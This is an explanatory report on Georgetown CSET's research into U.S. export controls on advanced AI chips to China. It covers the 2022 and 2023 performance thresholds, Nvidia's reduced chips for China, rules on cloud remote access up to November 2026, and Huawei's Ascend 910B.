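# CSET's research on U.S. chip export controls, 2022–2025

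## Which chips and buyers did the 2022 and 2023 rules cover?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, three CSET analysts studied how the restrictions worked. Jacob Feldgoise, whom CSET lists as a senior data research analyst, works on the supply chains of AI chips. Hanna Dohmen wrote several of the papers with him, and Emily Weinstein was a research fellow at the centre when the restrictions began. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the U.S. Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Such controls usually require the seller to apply for a licence rather than ban sales outright. BIS reviews each application under a stated policy, which for advanced chips going to China was a "presumption of denial".

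### The October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rule on 7 October 2022 and justified it on military grounds. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) states that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its own population. The Chinese government's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and military research, also made it hard for exporters to know where their products would end up. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022), Kendler, the official in charge of export administration, told exporters that keeping "as large of a lead as possible" had replaced the old aim of a relative advantage over competitors.

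The rule covered chips leaving the United States and, through a foreign direct product rule, chips that foreign factories make with U.S. technology or equipment. BIS also tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, its list of organisations to which exports need a licence. Suppliers needed licences for tools going to Chinese factories that could make logic chips with advanced transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM memory chips at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less, or NAND flash memory chips with 128 layers or more. U.S. persons controls barred American citizens, residents and companies from supporting those factories without a licence, even when the support involved no controlled items.

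For the chips themselves BIS used a two-part test. A chip needed a licence for China only if it met both conditions:

- it could exchange data with other chips, memory aside, at 600 gigabytes per second or more, adding up both directions and all connections; and
- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

Multiplying by bit length lets the rule compare chips that work on short numbers with chips that work on long ones. In the rule's own example, 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. The rule included the data-exchange condition, or interconnect speed, because developers train large AI models on many chips at once, and the chips must keep passing results to one another. *Where the Chips Fall*, from CSIS, another Washington research centre, traces the test to an assumption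 that AI capability came from raw processing power and the ability to network large numbers of chips.

The A100, a datacenter chip from the American company Nvidia, only just met both of the rule's conditions. Nvidia lists its speed as 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its chip-to-chip link as 600 gigabytes per second. Cutting either number by a few per cent would have put the chip outside the rule.

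By November 2022, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a chip whose data transfer rate it had reduced to 400 gigabytes per second to stay under the rule's limit, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. The rule also covered chips that a user could program to reach the limit, so Nvidia stressed that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed it". Nvidia also slowed the newer H100's transfer rate and renamed the chip for the Chinese market, according to Fortune (2023), with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue at stake. These changes slowed data transfer between chips but not the calculations on each chip.

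Two months after the rule, Weinstein told Nelson (2022), in the interview *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on the PRC*, that policymakers should assume companies would look for workarounds, and pointed to the A800 as an example. Weinstein did not think this was necessarily bad, because the United States also needs Nvidia to make money, so long as this does not harm national security. Weinstein thought the rule would likely cause "strategic delays or extra costs" for China in AI, and that only one company, Yangtze Memory Technologies, ran a major risk of having to shut down.

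Weinstein worried more about allies. Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea all have companies in the chip supply chain, and their governments disliked the foreign direct product rule because no country wants another to govern its exports. Weinstein thought unilateral U.S. controls might work in the short term but then become less effective or even counterproductive, because China would have too many ways around them. Weinstein advised using the rule as little as possible and negotiating shared controls. These were forecasts made with almost no data on the controls' effects, but the one about workarounds proved correct within a year.

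### The October 2023 thresholds

On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the chip test. BIS said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips below the old limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new test dropped the interconnect condition and was based on a chip's speed, its speed relative to its size, and whether its maker intended it for datacenters. CSET's *A Bigger Yard, A Higher Fence* (December 2023) explained the new criteria and applied them to more than 100 chips.

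The measure of speed, total processing performance (TPP), is almost the same quantity as in 2022:

*TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length*

The exporter calculates total processing performance (TPP) for every bit length the chip supports and uses the highest result. The calculation counts only the chip's speed on "dense" matrices. Nvidia also advertises 624 trillion operations per second for the A100 at 16 bits, but that figure is for "sparse" matrices, where the chip can skip zeros, and using it would wrongly double the TPP.

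Performance density brings in size:

*Performance density = TPP ÷ qualifying die area in square millimetres*

A die is a piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The qualifying area includes all logic dies with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, which manufacturers typically use at 16 nanometres and below. It includes cache but not separate memory stacks. A designer could therefore lower a chip's performance density by adding cache, but not by adding memory stacks or silicon made with an older process.

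Officials used the density threshold to cover weaker chips, since a buyer can compensate for less powerful chips by using more of them. CSET thinks that officials wanted to lower the speed threshold from 4,800 to 1,600, but that this alone would also have covered discontinued datacenter chips and ordinary gaming chips. Density distinguishes newer chips from older ones because better designs and manufacturing fit more operations per second into each square millimetre.

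The datacenter criterion turns on whether a company "designed or marketed" the chip for datacenters. BIS and company lawyers look for features such as a high-bandwidth connection socket, and they read press releases and datasheets, so a seller's own marketing affects the chip's legal status. Together the criteria lead to three outcomes:

| | Regular licence | Licence exception | No control |
|---|---|---|---|
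| Datacenter chip | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | TPP from 2,400 to under 4,800 and density from 1.6 to under 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to under 5.92 | Anything below these levels |
| Other chip | Never | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP under 4,800 |

Where a chip fits two columns, the regular licence applies. Under the exception, called Notified Advanced Computing, an exporter shipping to China must notify BIS in advance, and BIS and other agencies then have 25 calendar days to object. CSET calls this an "expedited license", although under the rule it is a notification.

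The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres, according to NVIDIA, so its density is its TPP of 4,992 divided by 826, or about 6.04. It needs a regular licence on two grounds: its TPP is above 4,800, and its TPP is above 1,600 with a density above 5.92. Neither TPP nor density depends on link speed. A version with a 400-gigabyte link did not meet the interconnect condition in 2022, so that year's rule did not cover it. In 2023 it needed the same licence as the original because its TPP and density were the same.

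Making the chip smaller does not help much either. If Nvidia had divided the A100 design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and an area of about 275 square millimetres. The density would still be 6.04, so each would need a regular licence. Quarter-size chips, with a TPP of 1,248, would avoid that requirement, but only if the company sold them separately. Exporters must calculate TPP and density at the highest level of integration up to a circuit board, so four of these chips on one board count as one product.

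Slowing the A100 by about 4 per cent without changing its size brings its TPP under 4,800 and its density to about 5.8, which puts it in the licence exception. Slowing it by a little more than half brings its TPP under 2,400 and takes it outside the controls altogether. Chip designers continued to make reduced versions for China. CSET later listed the H20, L20 and L2 among the chips that Nvidia produced by disabling interconnect channels and computation cores.

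The datacenter criterion makes a large difference for Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming chip. Its TPP is above 4,800, so on speed alone it belongs with the A100. But because Nvidia did not intend it for datacenters, an exporter to China only has to notify BIS and never needs a regular licence, whatever the chip's density. Whether this lighter treatment makes sense depends on how well gaming chips train large models. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* estimates that high-end consumer chips cost less than a tenth as much as datacenter chips and offer three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. It also estimates that datacenter chips would be about three times faster at training large models in 2025, and about five times faster by 2035. The distinction has a technical basis, but a buyer with enough money and patience could still build a significant system from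 gaming chips.

CSET concluded that the new criteria covered many chips beyond those needed to train the most advanced models, including strong gaming chips and weaker datacenter chips. It classified chips using public datasheets and news articles, and could not calculate density for some chips because it could not find their die area.

### Which buyers needed a licence

The 2022 rule applied to chips going to China and Macau. The 2023 rule added 43 countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. BIS took them from its existing lists of countries under a U.S. arms embargo and countries that raised concerns over national security or missile technology, but left out Israel and Cyprus. The worry was that controlled chips would reach China through third countries, particularly those with commercial and research ties to China in AI. By CSET's count, researchers in Pakistan,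 Saudi Arabia and Vietnam co-author AI papers with Chinese researchers more often than those in the other 40 countries do.

BIS also began to look at where a buyer has its headquarters. It had seen reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using datacenters outside China. Under the new test, a company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the chips are going. The same goes for companies from Macau and from other countries under a U.S. arms embargo. According to CSET, BIS had never before used a buyer's headquarters to prevent circumvention. CSET's examples, with the H100 as a regular-licence chip, show the results:

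| Shipment | Likely treatment under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|
| H100 to a buyer in China | Licence needed; BIS would probably refuse |
| H100 to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia | Licence needed; BIS would probably refuse |
| H100 to a subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud in Saudi Arabia | Licence needed; BIS would probably approve |
| H100 to a Tencent subsidiary in Germany | Licence needed; BIS would decide case by case |
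| RTX 4090 to a buyer in China | Notification 25 days ahead |
| RTX 4090 to a Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam | No licence |

In Saudi Arabia, every buyer of an H100 needs a licence, and whether BIS is likely to grant it depends on the headquarters test. In Germany, an otherwise ordinary buyer needs a licence only if its parent company is Chinese. The test covers only purchases, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from a foreign cloud provider. BIS addressed this gap in a remote-access rule of November 2026.

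Chinese firms that design their own chips face a different control. Many rely on foundries, companies such as Taiwan's TSMC that make chips to other firms' designs. A Chinese firm that uses U.S. software to design a chip above the thresholds needs a licence to send the design file abroad, and a foundry that makes the chip from an unlicensed file can become part of the violation. But CSET noted that foundries had no technology for working out TPP and density from a design file and relied mainly on what customers told them. TPP can also change after fabrication, because a package with several dies has a higher TPP than any one of them, and a single die may lose performance during testing and packaging.

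BIS therefore gave foundries a cruder warning sign. A foundry must investigate if a design points to a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data quickly. The A100 has 54.2 billion transistors and HBM, so a similar design would trigger the warning. CSET thought this had "likely made it significantly more difficult" for Chinese designers to get around the controls. That now looks too optimistic, since TSMC dies still reached Huawei.

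### General-purpose processors

A chip without HBM does not trigger the warning, and by 2024 some central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software, were crossing the performance thresholds without it. CSET's *A Growing Yard*, from August 2024, used a dataset that had grown to more than 900 AI chip products. Tesla's D1, which CSET classes as a CPU, and three models of Tachyum's Prodigy appeared to need a regular licence for China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon datacenter processors appeared to qualify for the licence exception.

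BIS probably did not mean the AI control to cover CPUs. Its list of example chips for that control includes graphics processors, tensor processors and many other types, but not CPUs, which are mentioned in a separate anti-terrorism control that BIS updated at the same time. However, the AI control's thresholds apply to any chip that reaches them.

CPUs reach the rules' performance thresholds because designers have been adding circuits that multiply and add matrices, the arithmetic on which AI models run. Usually a specialised AI chip does this work, but moving data to it from the CPU takes time, which matters when a user is waiting for an answer, and software that uses both chips is harder to write. A CPU that can do the matrix work itself avoids both problems. Alibaba Cloud was advertising Intel's Xeon CPUs as an alternative to AI chips for running trained models, and the South Korean company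 Naver was replacing Nvidia chips with Xeons for some applications.

Makers rarely publish a figure for a CPU's trillions of operations per second, so CSET worked it out:

*operations per core per cycle × number of cores × clock speed in gigahertz ÷ 1,000*

A hypothetical processor with 60 cores running at 3 gigahertz, each performing 250 8-bit operations per cycle, would perform 45 trillion operations per second and have a TPP of 360, far below any threshold. Adding a matrix unit that raised each core to 2,000 operations per cycle would increase the TPP to 2,880, enough for the licence exception if the density is at least 1.6. The calculation assumes, as BIS does for AI chips, that memory never slows the processor, so real performance will usually be lower.

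CSET did not recommend for or against a BIS exemption for CPUs. An exemption would give China more chips for running AI models and might free its scarce AI chips for developing new models. Without one, Intel and AMD would probably sell Chinese customers CPUs with the matrix circuits switched off, and some of those customers would move to domestic designers such as Loongson for fear of losing access to U.S. processors. China accounted for 27 per cent of Intel's 2023 revenue, though that figure covers the whole company, not just the affected Xeons. Feldgoise and Dohmen disclosed in the same paper that they also consult on semiconductor policy for the law firm Covington & Burling.

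If BIS kept its controls on CPUs, CSET wanted it to give foundries a warning sign that did not depend on HBM. CSET also asked for guidance on calculating a CPU's speed, for instance whether to use the base clock or the faster boost clock. Finally, it recommended that BIS check whether its rules covered the licensing of CPU designs and instruction sets from companies such as Arm, because a Chinese firm could otherwise use them to build the processors it could not buy.

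### Later changes to the chip rules

- December 2024: BIS restricted sales of HBM to China. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* cites an estimate that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.
- January 2025: BIS published the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. Harithas (2025) warned that a bloc of second-tier countries might chart a "Third Way". The Trump administration dropped the rule in May.
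- April to July 2025: The administration halted sales of the H20 to China and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia and AMD then agreed to hand over 15 per cent of their revenue from AI chip sales in China.
- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. Three people told The Information, for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals.
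- July 2026: Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China so far, as reported in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).
- August 2026: China let ByteDance and Tencent take H200 deliveries under import licences that it granted case by case, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Most of each company's U.S.-licensed allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.
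- November 2026: A House committee released the licence records. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives requests for 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips and approvals for more than 879,000, some of them for Alibaba and Tencent, which the U.S. government designates as Chinese military companies. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and carry the label "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they are no evidence of how many chips arrived.

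## Should the United States stop Chinese companies renting restricted chips?

After October 2022, a Chinese company that could not buy an A100 could still rent one from a cloud provider. The customer sends a program and data over the internet to a datacenter, the chips there run the program, and the results come back. The October 2022 rule did not cover this because it applied only to chips that moved, and a rented chip stays in the datacenter.

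BIS had already said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its export regulations, and it repeated this view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. BIS considered the provider to be selling a service, and thought the customer, if anyone, was the exporter.

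CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington research centre, examined this gap in two papers in 2023. As CSET explained in Part I, most export controls apply to goods, software or technology, even when they depend on who the buyer is or what the buyer plans to do, so they don't cover services. The remaining option was the U.S. persons controls, which restrict what people do. U.S. persons include American citizens, residents and companies, as well as anyone located in the United States. A separately established foreign subsidiary of a U.S. company is not a U.S. person, but an American who works there is. The controls apply only to people who know what their work is supporting.

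### Barring every user in China from advanced chips

Part I considered a control on any cloud service that gives a user in China access to a chip above the October 2022 thresholds. The control would cover every user, civilian or not, because of military-civil fusion. BIS arguably had the legal power to impose such a control but had not used it.

CSET and CNAS tried the idea on datacenters with different owners and locations. One example was a Chinese provider's datacenter in the United States, such as an Alibaba Cloud site in Virginia, with a customer in China:

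1. Alibaba buys controlled chips for the site. Nobody exports anything, so it needs no licence.
2. Alibaba rents the chips to the customer. This is a service, so again it needs no licence.
3. Suppose BIS now writes the new control. The datacenter is in the United States, which makes it a U.S. person, so BIS can arguably restrict the sale.
4. The control still depends on who makes the sale and what they know. Either the sales team must work in the United States, or the datacenter's U.S. employees must know who is using the controlled chips. CSET and CNAS thought such knowledge unlikely.

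If a team in Hangzhou signs up the customer and technicians in Virginia only keep the servers running, BIS has little basis to act, even though the chips are in the United States.

Foreign providers could also have avoided the control easily by taking Americans off their China sales teams, because no other country has an equivalent of the U.S. persons controls. U.S. providers could not do this, so they would have borne most of the burden. Providers also had no duty to find out where their customers were or which chips they used. BIS could penalise a provider only if it later discovered that the provider had known this, so providers had little reason to check. Chinese users could still rent or buy larger numbers of weaker chips that the rules did not cover. CSET and CNAS recommended against the control.

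### Barring military and security users from any U.S. cloud

In Part II, CSET and CNAS considered barring U.S. providers from selling any cloud service, whether it ran on advanced or ordinary chips, to customers who would use it to support China's military, security or intelligence activities. They gave as examples the People's Liberation Army and companies complicit in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

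BIS had more legal authority over what U.S. persons do. Since January 2021, the U.S. persons controls had covered support for weapons of mass destruction and for "military-intelligence" users, a term limited to the intelligence arms of foreign militaries. In December 2022, Congress used the annual defence act to let BIS regulate U.S. persons' support for "foreign military, security, or intelligence services" in general, even when the work involves no item subject to the export regulations. BIS had not yet issued a rule under this power when Part II came out in 2023.

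The worked example is a datacenter in Indonesia that belongs to a French provider, such as OVHcloud. The company is not a U.S. person, so U.S. authority depends on whether it employs one who takes part in the sale. An American sales manager would be enough, if the manager knew what the customer was doing:

| U.S. person knowingly involved? | Customer or purpose in China | U.S. authority in 2023 |
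|---|---|---|
| No | Any | None |
| Yes | Military intelligence, or weapons of mass destruction | Licence already required |
| Yes | Other military, security or intelligence services | Congress had authorised a control, but BIS had not written one |
| Yes | Ordinary company | Outside Part II's aim; arguably within BIS's power under Part I if the chip is a controlled one |

OVHcloud could avoid the question by moving the American to another account. France could not step in either, because it has no such control over its own citizens. Indonesia might have some authority of its own over a datacenter on its territory.

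CSET and CNAS thought a control on particular users might be more feasible than one on the whole country, but identifying those users would be difficult. Allies might not agree on which Chinese companies serve the security state, and the two centres thought it "nearly impossible" to be confident that any Chinese entity was purely commercial. Both papers therefore returned to know-your-customer rules, which would require providers to check who their customers are and where they are. CSET and CNAS expected either control to be ineffective without these rules.

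### Two answers to BIS

When BIS updated the chip rules in October 2023, it also asked the public what to do about cloud access. CSET replied in January 2024 that BIS should not restrict U.S. providers' sales to Chinese customers. It was most worried about Chinese providers' own datacenters outside China, which the new headquarters test already dealt with. It also thought that few Chinese organisations were seeking controlled chips from U.S. providers, and that this would continue while the gap in computing performance between China and the rest of the world stayed "relatively small". Finally, it judged that a control would do more harm than good, because customers would move to foreign providers, China would work harder at self-sufficiency, and the United States would see less of what Chinese AI developers were doing.

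In case BIS wanted a control anyway, CSET offered the two options from the 2023 papers, which could be used separately or together. It again stressed that both options would rely on know-your-customer checks.

The point about the headquarters test was weaker than it looked because the test covers only purchases. A Malaysian or Japanese company could buy the chips and rent them to Alibaba.

Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Janet Egan, then a student at Harvard Kennedy School, had answered the same request a month earlier in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023). They considered cloud access a better target for controls than chip sales. After a chip has left the country, the seller cannot see who uses it or for what, and cannot take it back. A few chips in China would matter little, but a buyer can combine many small purchases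 into a large system, so chip controls have to be blunt. A cloud provider sells only computing time. It already measures each customer's use for billing, and it can cut the customer off at any time.

Heim and Egan proposed know-your-customer checks for only the largest users. As a starting point, they accepted the threshold in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which was 10²⁶ operations to train one model. At the A100's full speed, that is about 3.7 million chip-days, or 40,000 chips running for three months. Below the threshold, providers would report every six months how much computing customers in each region were buying. They would also share information about customers close to the limit, to detect anyone splitting a large job between several providers. Heim and Egan suggested using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that would reveal only the customers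 that two providers had in common.

Heim and Egan agreed with CSET that a ban on all Chinese customers would be a mistake for the time being, but they differed on whether to restrict anyone. Heim and Egan wanted U.S. providers to immediately refuse large-scale computing to organisations on the Entity List. They proposed keeping a wider ban in reserve, since the government could impose it quickly if a new model proved dangerous. CSET was more doubtful about monitoring. BIS would have to detect that someone was training a large model, judge whether its capabilities were worrying, and then decide how to respond, and CSET saw technical and policy difficulties at every step.

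Heim and Egan's case for precision is convincing for providers that answer to U.S. law. It applies less to a datacenter in Johor or Jakarta, as they recognised when they warned that U.S. rules alone could send customers to less regulated countries.

The executive order required the Commerce Department to propose rules by 28 January 2024 under which U.S. providers would report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for cyberattacks. More than two years later, a CNAS researcher wrote in *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers, although both the Biden and Trump administrations had proposed one.

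### How much computing did Chinese companies rent?

Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used A100 and H100 chips through Amazon Web Services. The CNAS researcher noted that this came to light only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents. This suggests that CSET had little basis for measuring demand for U.S. providers, though a single university does not prove that demand was large.

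Most of the known activity took place through datacenters in other countries. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, collected the main cases for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank:

- INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a datacenter in Indonesia.
- Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider in December 2025 for access to 15,000 B200 chips.
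- Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.
- At least eleven Chinese organisations with links to the state sought restricted technology through cloud services in third countries.

All of this renting was legal. In Southeast Asia, many Chinese customers had reserved capacity for five to seven years. There were also suspicions about less open arrangements. McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that the Singapore company Megaspeed was suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to U.S. chips.

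IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s in total in 2026, which would raise its advanced AI computing by about 60 per cent. That implies roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents from other sources. The rental estimate depends on reports of what companies have contracted for, so it is much less certain than the individual deals.

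CSET's claim was about U.S. providers, and there is still little evidence about them. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably do rent inside the United States but prefer other countries, where Washington has less power to collect intelligence. CSET had also made its claim conditional on a small performance gap. But the claim did not remain a good reason to leave the cloud unrestricted. Part I had warned in 2023 that Chinese firms might turn to foreign clouds if the gap grew, and the French datacenter in Indonesia described in Part II was close to what INF Tech later used. The advice of January 2024 concentrated on Chinese-owned datacenters abroad and U.S. providers, but most of the known business went to other providers.

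### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has tried to settle the legal question with the Remote Access Security Act, which would change export control law to let BIS regulate remote access to a controlled item much as it regulates shipment. The House passed a version in 2024 that stalled in the Senate, and had passed a revised version by May 2026. If the bill became law, BIS would still have to write rules before any remote access was banned.

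The House and Senate texts define remote access differently. According to IAPS, the Senate definition covers only infrastructure as a service, where the customer rents bare machines. A Chinese lab could still train the same model on a managed platform, where the provider runs the machines and the customer brings the data. IAPS wants the Senate to add such platforms. The House definition is broader and appears to include finished software delivered over the internet, which could give BIS authority over foreigners' use of American AI models as well as chips.

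Supporters think it is inconsistent to forbid selling a chip but allow renting it. They also argue that offering to sell Chinese companies slightly weaker chips gives Washington little leverage as long as those companies can rent the best ones abroad. Tan raises several objections. China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, as it did in 2025. Datacenters in Southeast Asia might buy Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork. BIS already struggles to enforce the rules on hardware. And once the United States cut off cloud access, it could no longer use the threat of doing so as leverage.

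CSET's worry about losing sight of Chinese AI work comes up again in this debate, because U.S. law lets intelligence agencies collect information on foreigners from American cloud providers. If Tan is right that Chinese companies avoid U.S. datacenters for this reason, the United States has less visibility to lose than CSET supposed. The concern about Chinese chips seems more serious in the long run, though Chinese suppliers currently have few AI chips to export.

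### The November 2026 rule

BIS acted before Congress had finished, and its rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026 without a prior comment period. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for an export rule.

In their 2023 papers, CSET and CNAS said that the existing regulations allowed the government to control cloud services only through U.S. persons. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), instead controls chip exports, based on how the datacenter will use the chips. Anyone who ships advanced chips abroad needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a datacenter that supplies "significant" computing power to the companies that the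 headquarters test already stops from buying such chips freely. The Bureau will decide applications case by case.

BIS had used a milder form of this approach in January 2026. When it made H200 sales to China possible, it required know-your-customer checks and safeguards on remote access as conditions of the licence, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

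"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), added up over all the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the limit applies to a single datacenter or to several that operate as one over a network. About 2,400 A100s reach it. Tencent's 15,000 chips would exceed it at only 800 TPP each, half the lowest level at which BIS controls a datacenter chip. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would need about 5,200 each, only slightly more than an A100, which is two generations older. Tan considered INF Tech's cluster far too small to train a new frontier model, so the limit also covers projects well below that scale.

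The rule still applies after the chips are delivered. If a Malaysian datacenter buys chips for local customers and a year later begins renting them to Tencent in large quantities, the datacenter needs a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export. Datacenters that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Owners must also investigate whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control their customers, which amounts to a know-your-customer duty for large accounts.

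A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with U.S. headquarters are exempt from this part if the exporter files reports. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption does not cover the datacenter control, so a U.S. provider in Malaysia still needs a licence to serve large Chinese customers. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

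The proposals since 2023 differ in whom they would cut off and where the control applies:

| Proposal | Restricted customers | Computing covered | Where the control applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET–CNAS Part I | Anyone located in China | Any use of controlled chips | U.S. persons involved in the sale |
| CSET–CNAS Part II | Chinese military, security and intelligence users | Any cloud service | U.S. persons involved in the sale |
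| Heim and Egan | Organisations on the Entity List | Large-scale use of controlled chips | U.S. cloud providers |
| November 2026 rule | Companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country | More than 12 million TPP | Chips in datacenters abroad |

The French provider in Indonesia can no longer avoid the controls by reassigning an American employee, because it needs a licence for the chips themselves. The rule appears not to change the position of the Alibaba site in Virginia, described in Part I, because chips that a company buys and uses inside the United States are not exports, even if its parent is foreign. Tan had warned in May that restricting only foreign datacenters would encourage Chinese firms to rent in the United States instead. The Remote Access Security Act would cover both cases.

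BIS expects the rule to "undermine" Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on U.S. chips. Based on IAPS figures, China would lose about three-eighths of its advanced AI computing if it could no longer rent any chips. The actual loss should be smaller, because BIS may grant licences and customers may spread their work over small, unconnected datacenters. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which is useful to Alibaba and ByteDance. Chips rented for these systems can also train language models, and cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what their customers run.

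Lawyers are also likely to argue about earlier deals. The rule makes several statements about the legal status of datacenters that already served Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster calls these statements "contestable." The datacenters' operators had relied on a BIS position that was more than 17 years old.

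## How much progress did Huawei and SMIC make under the controls?

Chinese companies that can neither buy nor rent Nvidia's chips have one main alternative, the Ascend series from Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. Huawei designs the chips but has relied on foundries to make them. TSMC made the Ascend 910, Huawei's top AI chip of 2019, on a 7-nanometre process, then among the most advanced.

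BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC could still make Huawei's designs in Taiwan because those chips were not U.S. exports. In 2020 BIS closed this gap with a foreign direct product rule aimed at Huawei, which effectively stopped foreign foundries from making its chips. TSMC stopped making the Ascend 910's main die in September 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.

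Huawei turned to SMIC, China's most advanced foundry. A second generation, the Ascend 910B, appeared in technical documents in October 2022. In *Pushing the Limits*, a data snapshot CSET published in June 2024, Feldgoise and Dohmen compared the two generations using technical documents for the chips and for more than 20 server products that contained them.

| | Ascend 910 (2019) | Ascend 910B (2022) |
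|---|---|---|
| Foundry, according to CSET | TSMC | SMIC |
| Top speed at 16 bits, trillions of operations per second | 320 | 400 |
| Active cores | 30–32 | 20–25 |
| Units in each core | 1 matrix, 1 vector | 1 matrix, 2 vector |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 1,228 | Up to 1,600 |
| Chip-wide cache, megabytes | 32 | 192 |

The matrix unit does most of the arithmetic in an AI model, and the vector unit handles other steps. CSET thought the single vector unit in the older cores was probably too slow to keep up with the matrix unit.

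The 910B's top speed is 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 6,400 (400 × 16), compared with 4,992 for Nvidia's A100. Huawei was therefore selling what CSET called "the exact type of chip" that the controls were meant to keep from China, and Baidu, Tencent and iFLYTEK had bought it. But Huawei had needed at least two years to redesign the chip for SMIC. Meanwhile, Nvidia had tripled the A100's speed with the H100, which performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

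### Where the extra speed came from

CSET calculated the speed of each 910B model with a formula:

*trillions of operations per second = 8,704 × number of cores × clock speed in gigahertz ÷ 1,000*

In the formula, 8,704 is the number of operations one core performs per clock cycle. The 910B3 has 20 cores, so at 1.8 gigahertz the formula gives 313 trillion operations per second, which matches Huawei's figure. This is a weaker check than it seems, because CSET chose 1.8 gigahertz to produce that match. Huawei's documents list 1.65 gigahertz, which CSET considered an error because it would make the 910B3 identical to the 910B4, which Huawei rates at only 280 trillion. For the 910B4, the formula gives 287 trillion at 1.65 gigahertz, which is close to Huawei's rating.

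CSET attributed half of the increase in speed, from 320 for the 910 to 400 for the 910B, to a faster clock, a quarter to the second vector unit and a quarter to a change in counting. Huawei had counted only the matrix units' operations for the 910 but included the vector units' operations for the 910B. CSET estimated that the 910's speed would have been 340 if Huawei had counted both.

This split leaves out the fall in the number of cores. If the fastest 910 had 32 cores and the fastest 910B had 25, the steps are:

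| Step | Speed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 as advertised | 320 | |
| Count its vector units | 340 | +20 |
| Add a second vector unit to each core | 360 | +20 |
| Cut the cores from 32 to 25 | 281 | −79 |
| Raise the clock speed by 42 per cent | 400 | +119 |

CSET's figure of 40 for the clock is therefore correct only after subtracting the loss from having fewer cores. The clock alone added about three times as much. If the fastest 910 had 30 cores, the loss from fewer cores would be 60 and the gain from the clock would be 100.

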